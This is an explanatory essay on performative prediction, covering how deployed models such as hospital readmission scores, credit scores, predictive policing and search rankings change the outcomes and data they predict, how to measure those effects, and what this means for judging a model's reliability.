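# What reliability means for algorithms whose deployment changes what they predict

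## Why past accuracy does not settle reliability once a model is used

A predictive model uses records of earlier cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. Organisations usually judge such a model by its accuracy on past records. Then they act on its predictions, and the action may change the outcome, as often happens when the predictions are about people. Researchers in machine learning call this influence of a prediction on its own target performativity. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast it with weather forecasting, where predicting rain does not affect whether it rains.

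A hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of readmission within 30 days of discharge. The model gives 100 patients a 30% risk each. Nurses phone all 100 to check that they understand their medicines and have follow-up appointments, and 20 are readmitted. The model may have overestimated the risk, or the calls may have prevented some readmissions.

Of 100 patients with a score of 30%, 20 were readmitted, so the model's forecast of what happened was too high. But the hospital used the scores to decide whom to phone, and for that it needed to know how many patients would return without a call. If 30 would have, the model was right and the calls prevented ten readmissions. If 20 would have, the model overestimated the risk and the calls did nothing. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases, so it can't tell from them alone which is true.

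The numbers are invented, but the arrangement exists. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, runs a telephone follow-up programme for patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death within 30 days is 25% or more. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021), an observational study, estimated that the programme lowered readmissions in this group by about 2.5 percentage points. After the rollout, the ratio of observed to predicted events fell in this group and showed no significant change among lower-risk patients, as one would expect if follow-up was making the model look too pessimistic. A drop of ten points would be remarkable for phone calls. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) compared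 high-risk patients on a nurse's call list in British Columbia with others who received standard care. Patients on the list had 12% fewer emergency visits over 30 days, but not significantly fewer readmissions.

### Where the accuracy figure comes from

Most models of this kind come from supervised learning. The developer collects cases for which both the features (inputs such as age or length of stay) and the outcome are already on record. A computer then searches a family of functions for one with a low average loss on those cases, where the loss is a number that grows with the error of a prediction. One common choice of loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. A predicted probability of 0.3 then gives a loss of 0.49 for a patient who returns and 0.09 for one who does not.

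A low loss on the training data can overstate how accurate a model is, though. A flexible enough function will fit the accidents of that sample and do badly on new cases, which is called overfitting. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a deep neural network can fit even pure noise very well and then fail on the next sample. Developers therefore choose the function with one part of their data, the training set, and estimate its accuracy with the other, the test set, which must play no part in the choice. Strictly, a test set can be used only once, because a developer who adjusts the model after seeing the result has begun to fit the test set too.

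Keeping the test set separate from the training data provides a mathematical guarantee. If the test set contains $N$ cases drawn independently from a population, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the model's accuracy on the test set differs from its true accuracy in that population by more than $m$ is at most $2e^{-2Nm^2}$. With 1,000 test cases and a margin of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works internally. But the measured accuracy carries over to future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the test cases. This means that the same kinds of patients must appear in the same proportions, and patients with the same features must return at the same rate.

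Once nurses start phoning patients because of their scores, patients with the same features no longer return at the same rate. A larger test set does not help, because the test data come from a hospital that did not use scores to decide whom to phone. Raising $N$ from a thousand to a million only gives a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy without those calls.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

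A prediction can make its own outcome more likely (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-negating). *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and it fills up.

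Acting on a prediction can make it look less or more accurate, depending on what people do. If a hospital phones patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, fewer of them return, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical intensive care unit that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with a score of 9% doesn't receive ECMO and dies, and the recorded death appears to confirm the prediction.

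The term "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do something instead of describing it, as when saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet. Ortmann's *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* traces how the sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie borrowed the term for economic theories that change the markets they describe. MacKenzie's best-known example is a model of option prices that traders took up in the 1970s, after which real prices moved closer to the model. The borrowing was loose, because saying "I bet" makes a bet by convention, whereas a risk score changes an outcome only through a chain of causes. The causal kind of performativity is the one that matters in machine learning.

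Social scientists wrote about this problem decades before it was called performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so make itself wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling bank runs in 1948, and in 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon identified a condition under which a published forecast can still come true. Little of this work reached machine learning until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) incorporated the effect of predictions on their outcomes into the mathematics of supervised learning.

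Their main tool is the distribution map, $D$. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, then $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of features and outcomes that would arise if people made their decisions with that model. The data that arise once a model is in use are its induced data, and the model's average loss on them is its performative risk. Ordinary supervised learning assumes, usually implicitly, that $D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$.

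Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the map with a biased coin that carries a mark $X$ of either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, but the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is its natural bias and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. If $\mu = 0.2$, coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time under a model with $\theta = 0$, which predicts one half for every coin. A developer who fits a new model to those data gets $\theta = 0.2$, which predicts 70% for coins marked +1, and a large test set will confirm it. Once that model is in use, the same coins land heads 75% of the time if $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 65% of the time if $\varepsilon = -0.25$. The prediction is inaccurate even in the first case, where it is self-fulfilling, because it raises the frequency of heads past the 70% it predicted.

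The map depends on the whole arrangement around the model. If the hospital keeps its model but halves the number of nurses, the data change although $\theta$ has not. The basic theory assumes that the same model induces the same data whenever it is deployed, which is only roughly true for most organisations. Nobody sees the map directly, either. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) stresses, a learner can only deploy a predictor and observe the data that follow. The hospital learns what its patients do under its present model and calls, but not what the same patients would have done under others.

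In the hospital case, the score changes whether patients return but not their age or length of stay, which were recorded before the model ran. This special case is called outcome performativity. In lending, both outcomes and features can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank whose high interest rates push risky borrowers towards default, which changes outcomes, and whose customers change their payment habits to get a better score, which changes features. Hospitals may fit the special case for only one round, because the Kaiser model uses recent admissions as an input. If a phone call prevents a readmission, it can also change the patient's features at the next admission.

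### Calibration and discrimination

When a prediction is a probability, "accuracy" can mean at least two things. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about three in ten patients with a score of 30% return. Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients by risk. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve, or C statistic), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returns had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half.

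Suppose two patients with scores of 60% and 30% return, and two with scores of 40% and 10% do not. The returning patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a returning and a non-returning patient, so the AUC is 0.75, about the same as the 0.756 that Marafino and colleagues report for the Kaiser model. Random scores would give 0.5. Halving all four scores leaves the AUC at 0.75, though the stated probabilities are quite different. Giving everyone the average risk instead makes calibration perfect but lowers the AUC to 0.5.

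Putting a model to use can move both. Add to the hospital case a second group of 100 patients with a score of 10%, whom nobody phones, and compare three situations:

| Situation | Returns in the 30% group | Returns in the 10% group | Average squared loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model not yet in use | 30 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Hospital phones the 30% group | 20 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Hospital denies the 30% group a rehabilitation place | 40 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

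When the calls prevent ten readmissions, the AUC falls because the high-risk patients have come to resemble the low-risk ones. When denying people rehabilitation causes ten readmissions, the AUC rises. The loss, where lower is better, improves with the calls and worsens with the denial, because at a score of 0.3 a patient who stays at home adds less to the loss than one who returns. Calibration in the 30% group is off by ten points in both cases. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* formally describes a whole set of models whose use harms a group of patients while discrimination stays good, so the result in the harmful row is not due to the round numbers used here.

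### Change that would have come anyway

Data also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Grote and colleagues cite COVID-19, many of whose early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both sources of change into one formula:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

The data at time $t$ combine a share $1-\alpha_t$ that responds to the model with a share $\alpha_t$ from a distribution $P_t$ that drifts on its own. Suppose the two shares are equal. Of the patients whom the calls can influence, 20% return, while 40% of the others return because of a bad flu winter. The overall rate is then 30%, as the model predicted. The hospital might conclude that its model is accurate and its calls are useless, even though the prediction was off by ten percentage points for each half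 of the patients.

The Kaiser figures show how much this can matter. Among patients above the risk threshold, the estimated readmission rate fell only from 26.9% before the programme to 26.5% afterwards. But patients were arriving sicker over those years, and readmissions across the whole system rose from 12.1% in 2010 to 13.3% in 2018. Marafino and colleagues reached their 2.5-point estimate by adjusting for illness and comparing the change among patients above the threshold with the change among those below it, few of whom received calls from the programme. This method assumes that readmission rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which data from earlier years can make plausible but cannot prove.

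Comparing patients with high and low scores after deployment cannot show whether the prediction itself changes the outcome, since the scores differ because the patients do. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences* that such a comparison shows at most that the two groups have different outcomes. They assign predictions at random to test for an effect of the prediction.

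## Finding how a model changes its data, and by how much

A deployed model can change three things in later data: the features of the people it scores, their outcomes, and the labels, which are an organisation's records of those outcomes. Which of these it changes depends on what people do with the scores, so it makes sense to trace how they use them before measuring any changes.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses the standard terms for changes in features and outcomes. Covariate shift is a change in the features alone. For example, a triage system might change which patients come to a hospital, while the same symptoms still point to the same conditions. Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on features, as when phone calls prevent readmissions. Neither term quite covers a change only in what gets recorded, which can happen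 when a police force uses a model to plan its patrols.

### Someone acts on the score

In the hospital example, the score affects the outcome through a nurse, who phones only some patients. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a job centre that gives training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, they find jobs sooner and the predictions look too pessimistic. Schools in Wisconsin use dropout predictions in the same way. A prediction may also affect the outcome without a programme. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, cite the Pygmalion effect, in which pupils do better because their teachers expect more of them.

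These are all cases of outcome performativity, in which the prediction changes the outcome but not the features. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe it with a function $p^*(x,\hat y)$, the probability of the outcome for someone with features $x$ who receives the prediction $\hat y$. Ordinary supervised learning leaves out $\hat y$. For a hospital patient, $p^*$ might be 0.30 if the score is below the threshold for a call and 0.20 if it is above.

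The notation assumes that only the patient's own prediction matters. That is reasonable if nurses phone everyone with a score above 25%. But if they phone the 100 patients with the highest scores, a patient can lose her call because other patients' scores went up, so the hospital needs to record the calls as well as the scores.

The people who act on the scores may change too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) allows that using an algorithm on earlier cases may affect how a person decides the current one. It recommends estimating the immediate effect of the algorithm's help separately from slower effects such as habituation. A nurse who has phoned fifty patients and found them all fine may take the next score less seriously, so an effect that a hospital measures in the first month may not last.

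### The people scored adapt

Borrowers have more reason than most patients to find out what raises their score. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a hypothetical bank whose model for predicting loan defaults does well for some weeks and then gets worse, because people who reapply have adjusted their finances just enough to pass.

Researchers call this strategic classification. In the usual model, each applicant knows the bank's rule and moves from their present features $x$ to whichever features $x'$ give the greatest benefit after costs:

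$$\max_{x'}\; v\,f(x') - c(x,x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is 1 if the bank approves the application and 0 if not, $v$ is what the loan is worth to the applicant, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the change. Suppose the bank approves scores of 600 or more, the loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and each extra point costs them $10. Then everyone with a score from 551 to 599 raises it to exactly 600, and nobody else changes their score.

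Deploying a model clearly changes people's features, but Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that work on strategic classification usually assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. That assumption is right for an applicant who pays off debts and becomes a safer borrower, but wrong for one who only makes the file look better. Suppose 12% of applicants with a credit score of 580 default, and 8% of those with a score of 600. If 100 people at 580 pay off debts to reach 600, they may default at 8%, like the 100 who were already there. If they reach 600 through cosmetic changes, they still default at 12%, and the default rate at 600 rises to 10%. The model's prediction of 8% is then too low, even though its training data included many applicants with that score.

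Patients can do this too. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview to get the follow-up care that comes with a high score.

### A ranking determines what people see

A search engine puts the pages it predicts to be most relevant at the top, and people tend to click on results near the top. Moving a page up gets it more clicks at once, though the page is no more relevant than before. If the company uses clicks as its label for relevance, the label partly reflects the company's own ranking, so it has to correct the clicks for how visible each result was.

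Features can also change, but more slowly. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes video makers who change the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher in a platform's recommendations. A single ranking can therefore affect what viewers watch now and, later, which videos are available.

### Predictions steer the collection of data

Police records of crime come partly from residents' reports and partly from what officers find on patrol. If a department sends patrols where a model predicts crime, then trains the model on what the patrols find, areas without patrols add nothing to the training data, even if crimes happen there. The recorded labels can therefore change a lot even if crime itself doesn't.

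*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to show how far this can go. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and the share of each colour represents the police department's current estimate of where crime is. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

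Say that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, B produces 52.4% of the new records, which is its true share of crime. But those records add black balls, so patrols go to B more often and find more there. When B's share of the urn is $b$, its expected share of new records is

$$\frac{0.11\,b}{0.11\,b + 0.10\,(1-b)}$$

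This is larger than $b$ for every value between 0 and 1, so the share keeps drifting upwards, and in the long run every patrol goes to B. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If it started with one of each, every split is equally likely.

Reports from residents limit the error, because they come in regardless of where police patrol. If reports and crimes discovered by patrols have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts 53.6% of patrols in B in the long run. The error grows when the areas differ more. If B has twice as much crime as A, it gets 73% of patrols instead of the 67% that would match its share of crime.

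Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records according to how often patrols visit. If 90% of patrols go to district A, the department drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in district B. They simulated this with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Without the correction, the urn model came to send every patrol to the busier of two districts, although estimated drug use there justified only 56.7%, and the correction kept the share near that figure. The same filter helped PredPol, a commercial program, whose predictions then fluctuated noisily around the right ratio.

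These simulations assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate, which is doubtful, and that patrols do not deter it. If patrols do deter crime, they change outcomes as well as labels, and discarding records will not separate the two effects.

### Why past data are not enough

Once an organisation knows the path, it will want to know the size of the effect. The obvious place to look is its own records. For outcome performativity, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that these are generally not enough if the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, as most models do. The quantity of interest is

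$$\mathcal M_Y(x,\hat y) = \mathbb E\,[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\,]$$

This is the average outcome for people with features $x$ if we set their prediction to $\hat y$, regardless of what the model would have predicted. The records pair each $x$ with only one $\hat y$, so they contain no examples of outcomes for the same $x$ under a different prediction.

Suppose a hospital's score predicts a readmission risk of 10 percentage points for each admission in the past year, but the observed readmission rate is 8 points per admission. The underlying risk may be 10 points per admission, with each point of score lowering the readmission rate by a fifth of a point. It may also be 8 points, with the score having no effect, or 6 points, with each point of score raising the rate by a fifth of a point. All three explanations fit the records perfectly, however many patients there are.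 They differ only in what they imply about other models. If the hospital switches to a score of 5 points per admission, they imply readmission rates of 9, 8 and 7 points per admission, respectively.

A model fitted to the old data without the old score will be wrong once a new score is in use, and Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang bound the error. With squared loss and a linear feedback effect of strength $\alpha$, the added loss is exactly $\alpha^2$ times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions, so it is zero only if there is no feedback or the two models make the same predictions.

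### Breaking the link between features and predictions

The most direct solution is to randomize the scores. If the hospital adds a small random amount to each score before the nurses see it, patients with the same features get different scores, and any systematic difference in their outcomes is due to the score. The hospital can only learn about scores that such patients had some chance of getting, a condition called overlap. With random changes of up to five points, it can draw conclusions about a new model whose scores are within five points of the old ones, but not about one whose scores differ by twenty.

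If the score affects patients only through the decision to phone them, the hospital can randomise who gets a call instead of altering the scores, for instance by drawing lots among patients with similar scores.

When nobody can randomise, a cut-off may provide another way to estimate the effect. If nurses phone everyone with a predicted risk of 25% or above, patients at 24.9% and 25.1% are almost alike, but only those at 25.1% get a call. The size of any sudden drop in readmissions at the cut-off estimates the effect of calling. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The estimate applies only to patients near 25%, unless we assume that the effect of a call doesn't depend on the patient's features and so is the same for a patient at 60%. The method also fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they are on. For example, borrowers who have worked their way up to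 a credit score of exactly 600 are not comparable with those who stayed at 599.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found another way to measure a model's effect on its data, which works when the model is more complex than the process it predicts. If a score rises with the square of the number of past admissions while the underlying risk rises in a straight line, any curve in the observed readmission rate must come from the score. This requires no experiment, but it does require knowing that the underlying risk rises in a straight line, which a hospital usually won't know.

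The researchers tried all three routes on US census data about income, with simulated feedback added. For each, they trained a new model to predict the outcome from the features and the earlier prediction. When the earlier predictions were a linear function of the features, including them made the results worse, because the new model attributed all of the features' effects to them. When the earlier predictions contained even a little random noise, came from a more complex model or were rounded, the new model did about as well as one trained on data from the system it was supposed to anticipate. But the researchers had built the feedback to meet their own conditions, so an organisation can't tell from these results whether its own case meets them.

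Comparisons between individuals can also mislead when one person's prediction affects someone else. If a navigation company sends one randomly chosen driver down a side street, that driver gets home early, but if it sends everybody, the street fills up. The company would have to randomise whole cities or days to measure a new model's effect on traffic.

### Performative power

The size of an effect depends on the alternative one compares with. A hospital might ask what happens if it stops using its model, and a regulator might ask how much a platform could change people's behaviour if it wanted to. For the regulator's question, Hardt and colleagues define performative power:

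$$P=\sup_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\,\big[d(z_i,\,z_i^f)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, and $f$ is any action open to the firm, such as deploying a particular predictor. User $i$'s current data are $z_i$, the data would be $z_i^f$ under action $f$, and $d$ measures the difference between the two. Performative power is the largest average change the firm could cause. The "sup" means the largest value or, strictly, the smallest number that the average change does not exceed under any action.

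For a video platform, the data might be the minutes a viewer spends each day on one genre. If a new ranking makes half the viewers watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, average viewing time stays the same, but performative power is at least ten minutes. An experiment that compares group averages would not detect this change, and nobody can observe the same viewer under both rankings at once. Any effect the experiment does find is still a lower bound on performative power, because the firm could change viewing time by at least that much.

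In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model of strategic classification, a monopoly can have a lot of power because people will go to as much trouble as the service is worth to them, while two firms with interchangeable services may have none. Researchers can also apply this definition of power to older studies. Hardt and colleagues used a study of search advertisements to derive a lower bound on power of 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about 21%, from the position of an advertisement alone.

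Perdomo and colleagues use another measure, sensitivity, which limits how far the distribution of data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. It's convenient in proofs, but a unit of parameter change means little to a manager. *Performative Learning Theory* suggests the performative response rate, the share of people in a sample who changed what they did because of the prediction. A navigation company may be able to measure this by counting drivers who changed their route, but a hospital can't count the patients who would have come back without a call.

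### An experiment on Google and Bing

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured search engines' power over which results people click. They changed the results inside the user's browser, so they did not need the companies' cooperation. The researchers personally recruited 85 volunteers, who installed a browser extension called Powermeter. Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement of the results at random and displayed it.

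Some arrangements swapped two ordinary results, others removed advertisements or shopping boxes, and a control arrangement left the page alone. If someone reloaded the page or repeated a search, the arrangement stayed the same. The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days, in case people behaved differently at the start, and clicks for which the extension could not reliably identify the elements on the page. This left 45,625 of 56,971 clicks. Results that moved down lost a large part of their clicks:

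| Change | Fall in the result's share of clicks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Google, first result to second place | 19 points (from 43% to 24%) | 44% |
| Google, first result to third place | 27 points | 63% |
| Google, second result to third place | 6 points | 39% |
| Bing, first result to second place | 26 points | 53% |

The Bing figure is much less certain because only about 500 of the clicks were on Bing. Relevance also affected clicks on Google, where the original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there. Shopping boxes and advertisements added to the effect of position. On searches where Google would show a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place on a page with both shopping boxes and advertisements.

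The design follows a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google had demoted rival price-comparison services in its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt calculate that Google could redirect about 30% of a rival's visitors if 80% of the rival's visitors come through Google and 70% of those Google visitors come while the rival is among the top two results. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

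The 85 volunteers knew the researchers, so they were not a random sample of the public. But the Commission reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom when a result moved two places, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to these volunteers. It is harder to tell what would happen if the change were permanent. Users might learn to look further down the page, or the demoted result might sink further once Google trained its ranking on the new clicks.

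*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment that followed outcomes for two months. The effects of the recommender's learning from users' reactions outweighed the intended effects and even reversed them. An experiment that measures only the first response can therefore get the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

In another recent study, Gower-Winter and Krempl found very little effect. They used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page, and treated the position as a prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data ($p = 0.014$) but not detectably in the women's ($p = 0.87$). Even for men, the effect was so small that it was detectable in only about half of random samples of 100,000. Moving an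 item sideways is a much milder change than moving it down a list, so this does not conflict with the findings on search.

### Choosing a method and paying for it

If an organisation can randomise, its main cost is the number of people it needs, which depends on the size of the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for two equal groups that get different predictions at random. If the outcome occurs at rates $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, the number needed in each group is

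$$N = 3.84\cdot\frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two rates and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The formula is a little optimistic. It gives the size at which an average result only just reaches the threshold, so about half of all experiments of that size would miss the effect. An 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many people:

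| Readmissions without and with a call | Patients per group by the formula | Patients per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 145 | 300 |
| 30% and 27.5% | 2,500 | 5,100 |
| 30% and 29% | 16,000 | 33,000 |

The effect in the middle row is about the size that Marafino and colleagues estimated for Kaiser Permanente. A single hospital could take years to collect that many high-risk patients. The test also compares only overall rates, so it would show no effect if calls helped some patients and harmed as many others.

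Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if the effect is too subtle to detect and further random assignment is too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless some other method is available. That seems too strict when little is at stake. If a test with 5,100 patients per group finds no effect, a large effect is at least unlikely. A test with 145 per group could miss a large effect, so a hospital that ran one could easily conclude that its calls do nothing even if they work as well as Kaiser's.

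Randomising may do little harm where help is already scarce. If nurses have time to phone only half the patients above the threshold, choosing them at random leaves the number of calls unchanged, though some calls may go to patients who need them less. In intensive care, random predictions of survival would be indefensible. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that regulation keeps lenders from assigning interest rates at random. Platforms have more freedom, but their users notice when results get worse. An experiment on Bing for the European Commission's investigation had to stop after a week for this reason, so Powermeter made only small changes.

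A bank that can't randomise can compare applicants just above and just below its cut-off, provided they can't easily move across it. Only cases close to the cut-off are informative, so the bank needs many more records than it would if it randomised, and it learns little about its safest and riskiest applicants. An organisation that has retrained its model several times may also be able to estimate the feedback by comparing successive versions. For predictive policing, the first thing to record is how often patrols visit each area, because the correction depends on it.

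An organisation should store the prediction each person received, the model version that produced it and the action that followed, whatever method it hopes to use. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found that benchmark datasets rarely include even the predictions. Predictions are easy to store when they are made, but an organisation that has overwritten its old model may be unable to reconstruct them.

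## Choosing what the model should be reliable for

A hospital that has measured the effect of its phone calls still has to decide whether its model should predict readmissions with or without those calls. When predictions come true because people acted on them, it is unclear what a good track record shows.

### Trusting a process for its results

According to process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, reading a street sign in daylight justifies a belief about the street's name, even for someone who knows nothing about optics, but guessing the name does not, even if the guess is right. The theory suits machine learning because often nobody can explain how a complex model arrived at a prediction.

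In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies reliabilism to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Durán stresses that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record, so a reliable algorithm would usually be right over a suitable range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet.

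When people act on predictions, though, the track record reflects the propensity of the model and the people together. The intensive care unit, for example, withholds ECMO from patients with a low predicted chance of survival. If most of these patients can't survive without it, nearly all of the unit's predictions of death will come true, even if the scores are random.

Grote and colleagues discuss two proposals about where a model must be reliable. Vandenburgh argues that a model gives us knowledge only if it would also predict accurately in counterfactual situations. Buijsman requires only that the model be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones, over a range wide enough to show that it isn't right by accident. In intensive care, the two requirements are nearly the same, because if doctors use the score to decide who gets ECMO, Buijsman's range has to include circumstances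 in which the same patients receive it.

### Indicators of reliability

Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán looks for indicators of it. Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy on test data or the use of methods that have worked before. Others concern the science behind the algorithm, including the expertise of the people who build and use it. Durán also includes the debates and further tests through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's results.

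On this view, high accuracy alone does not justify believing a model's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from everyone else, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that overfitting did not produce the first result. But the network had no connection to any research on crime, and Durán concludes that its output does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal.

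Another of Durán's examples is closer to the hospital's problem. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as low risk. The scores were accurate because hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively, but doctors would assume the scores described the risk under ordinary care. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low scores, it would take away the treatment that had kept their risk low.

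Durán doesn't say how much each indicator should count, or what to do when they conflict. Grote and colleagues have a more basic objection. Earlier versions of the theory relied partly on a history of successful use and on the trust of experts, and both presuppose that the field already has sound standards. New models often disrupt those standards. For instance, people still dispute how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk estimates. The theory may therefore assume the standards it was supposed to provide.

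Performativity makes this objection stronger. Doctors who withhold ECMO from patients with low scores will see those patients die, and may trust the score more after each death. Their trust then adds no evidence beyond the track record, since both come from the same deaths. Durán could fairly reply that experts also know things they did not learn from the model's results, for example that ECMO has saved similar patients elsewhere. But the list of indicators, which Durán does not claim is complete, would still need another entry for what people do with the predictions.

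### Errors without an error signal

*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) argues that a self-fulfilling prediction can hide the mistakes that went into it. In its hypothetical example, three police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but the predictions are essentially random because of an unnoticed software fault.

The first captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime, so the predictions appear right. The second rotates the officers in those areas daily to share out the difficult work, but keeps their number the same. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, and she starts looking for the fault. The third keeps officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. They record little crime there, so she also notices that something is wrong.

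After a month, the first captain trusts the predictions more than she did at the start. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. It differs from the runaway loop that Ensign and colleagues studied because nobody has to retrain the model on the new records, and the captain only has to rely on it more.

She treats recorded crime as independent of her patrols, although her patrols affect it. King and Mertens call this a process mistake. They think it is easier to make when one group produces the predictions and another uses them, and they found an article in the *Harvard Business Review* that recommends this arrangement to managers.

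People can know that a prediction influenced an outcome and still not learn whether the prediction was right. Suppose doctors use a test to predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. They know that the withdrawal led to the death, but nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. If doctors become more confident in the test because no patient has proved it wrong, they are mistaking a lack of feedback for evidence that the test is accurate.

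The argument is most convincing in cases like this, where the action almost determines the outcome. Self-fulfilling predictions may still produce an error signal when they are probabilities, as with the coins that landed heads 75% of the time after a prediction of 70%. Self-negating predictions produce error signals, but a hospital could misread one and stop making calls that work.

### An applicant who is not hired

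King and Mertens quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who warn that labelling someone a "bad hire" can make that person harder to employ. Suppose a company's model gives 100 applicants a 70% chance of failing in their first year and another 100 a 20% chance. The company hires only the second group, and 20 of them fail. The model correctly predicted the failure rate among the people hired, but the company never learns how the others would have done.

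This differs somewhat from the first police captain's situation. A rejected applicant never does the job, so the prediction that she would fail in it does not come true. The company gets neither an error signal nor false confirmation, unless it treats its good record with the people it hired as evidence about those it rejected. But a prediction that she will be out of work in a year can fulfil itself if many employers use the same score and all of them reject her. Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling therefore depends on exactly what it predicts.

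King and Mertens mention one remedy, a control group for whom nobody uses the predictions. The company could hire ten of the 100 low-scoring applicants at random. If the model is right, about seven of them will fail. If low scorers are no worse than the others, about two will. If the company decides in advance to count five or more failures as support for the model, it will draw the wrong conclusion less than 5% of the time, whichever is true.

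The managers of these ten people must not know their scores. A manager who expects an employee to fail may help her less, so she does worse, or may rate the same work lower. King and Mertens illustrate this distinction with teachers, whose expectations can change how much a pupil learns or only how kindly they mark the pupil's essays. Either effect would make the company's model look better than it is.

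### Judging a model by what its use achieves

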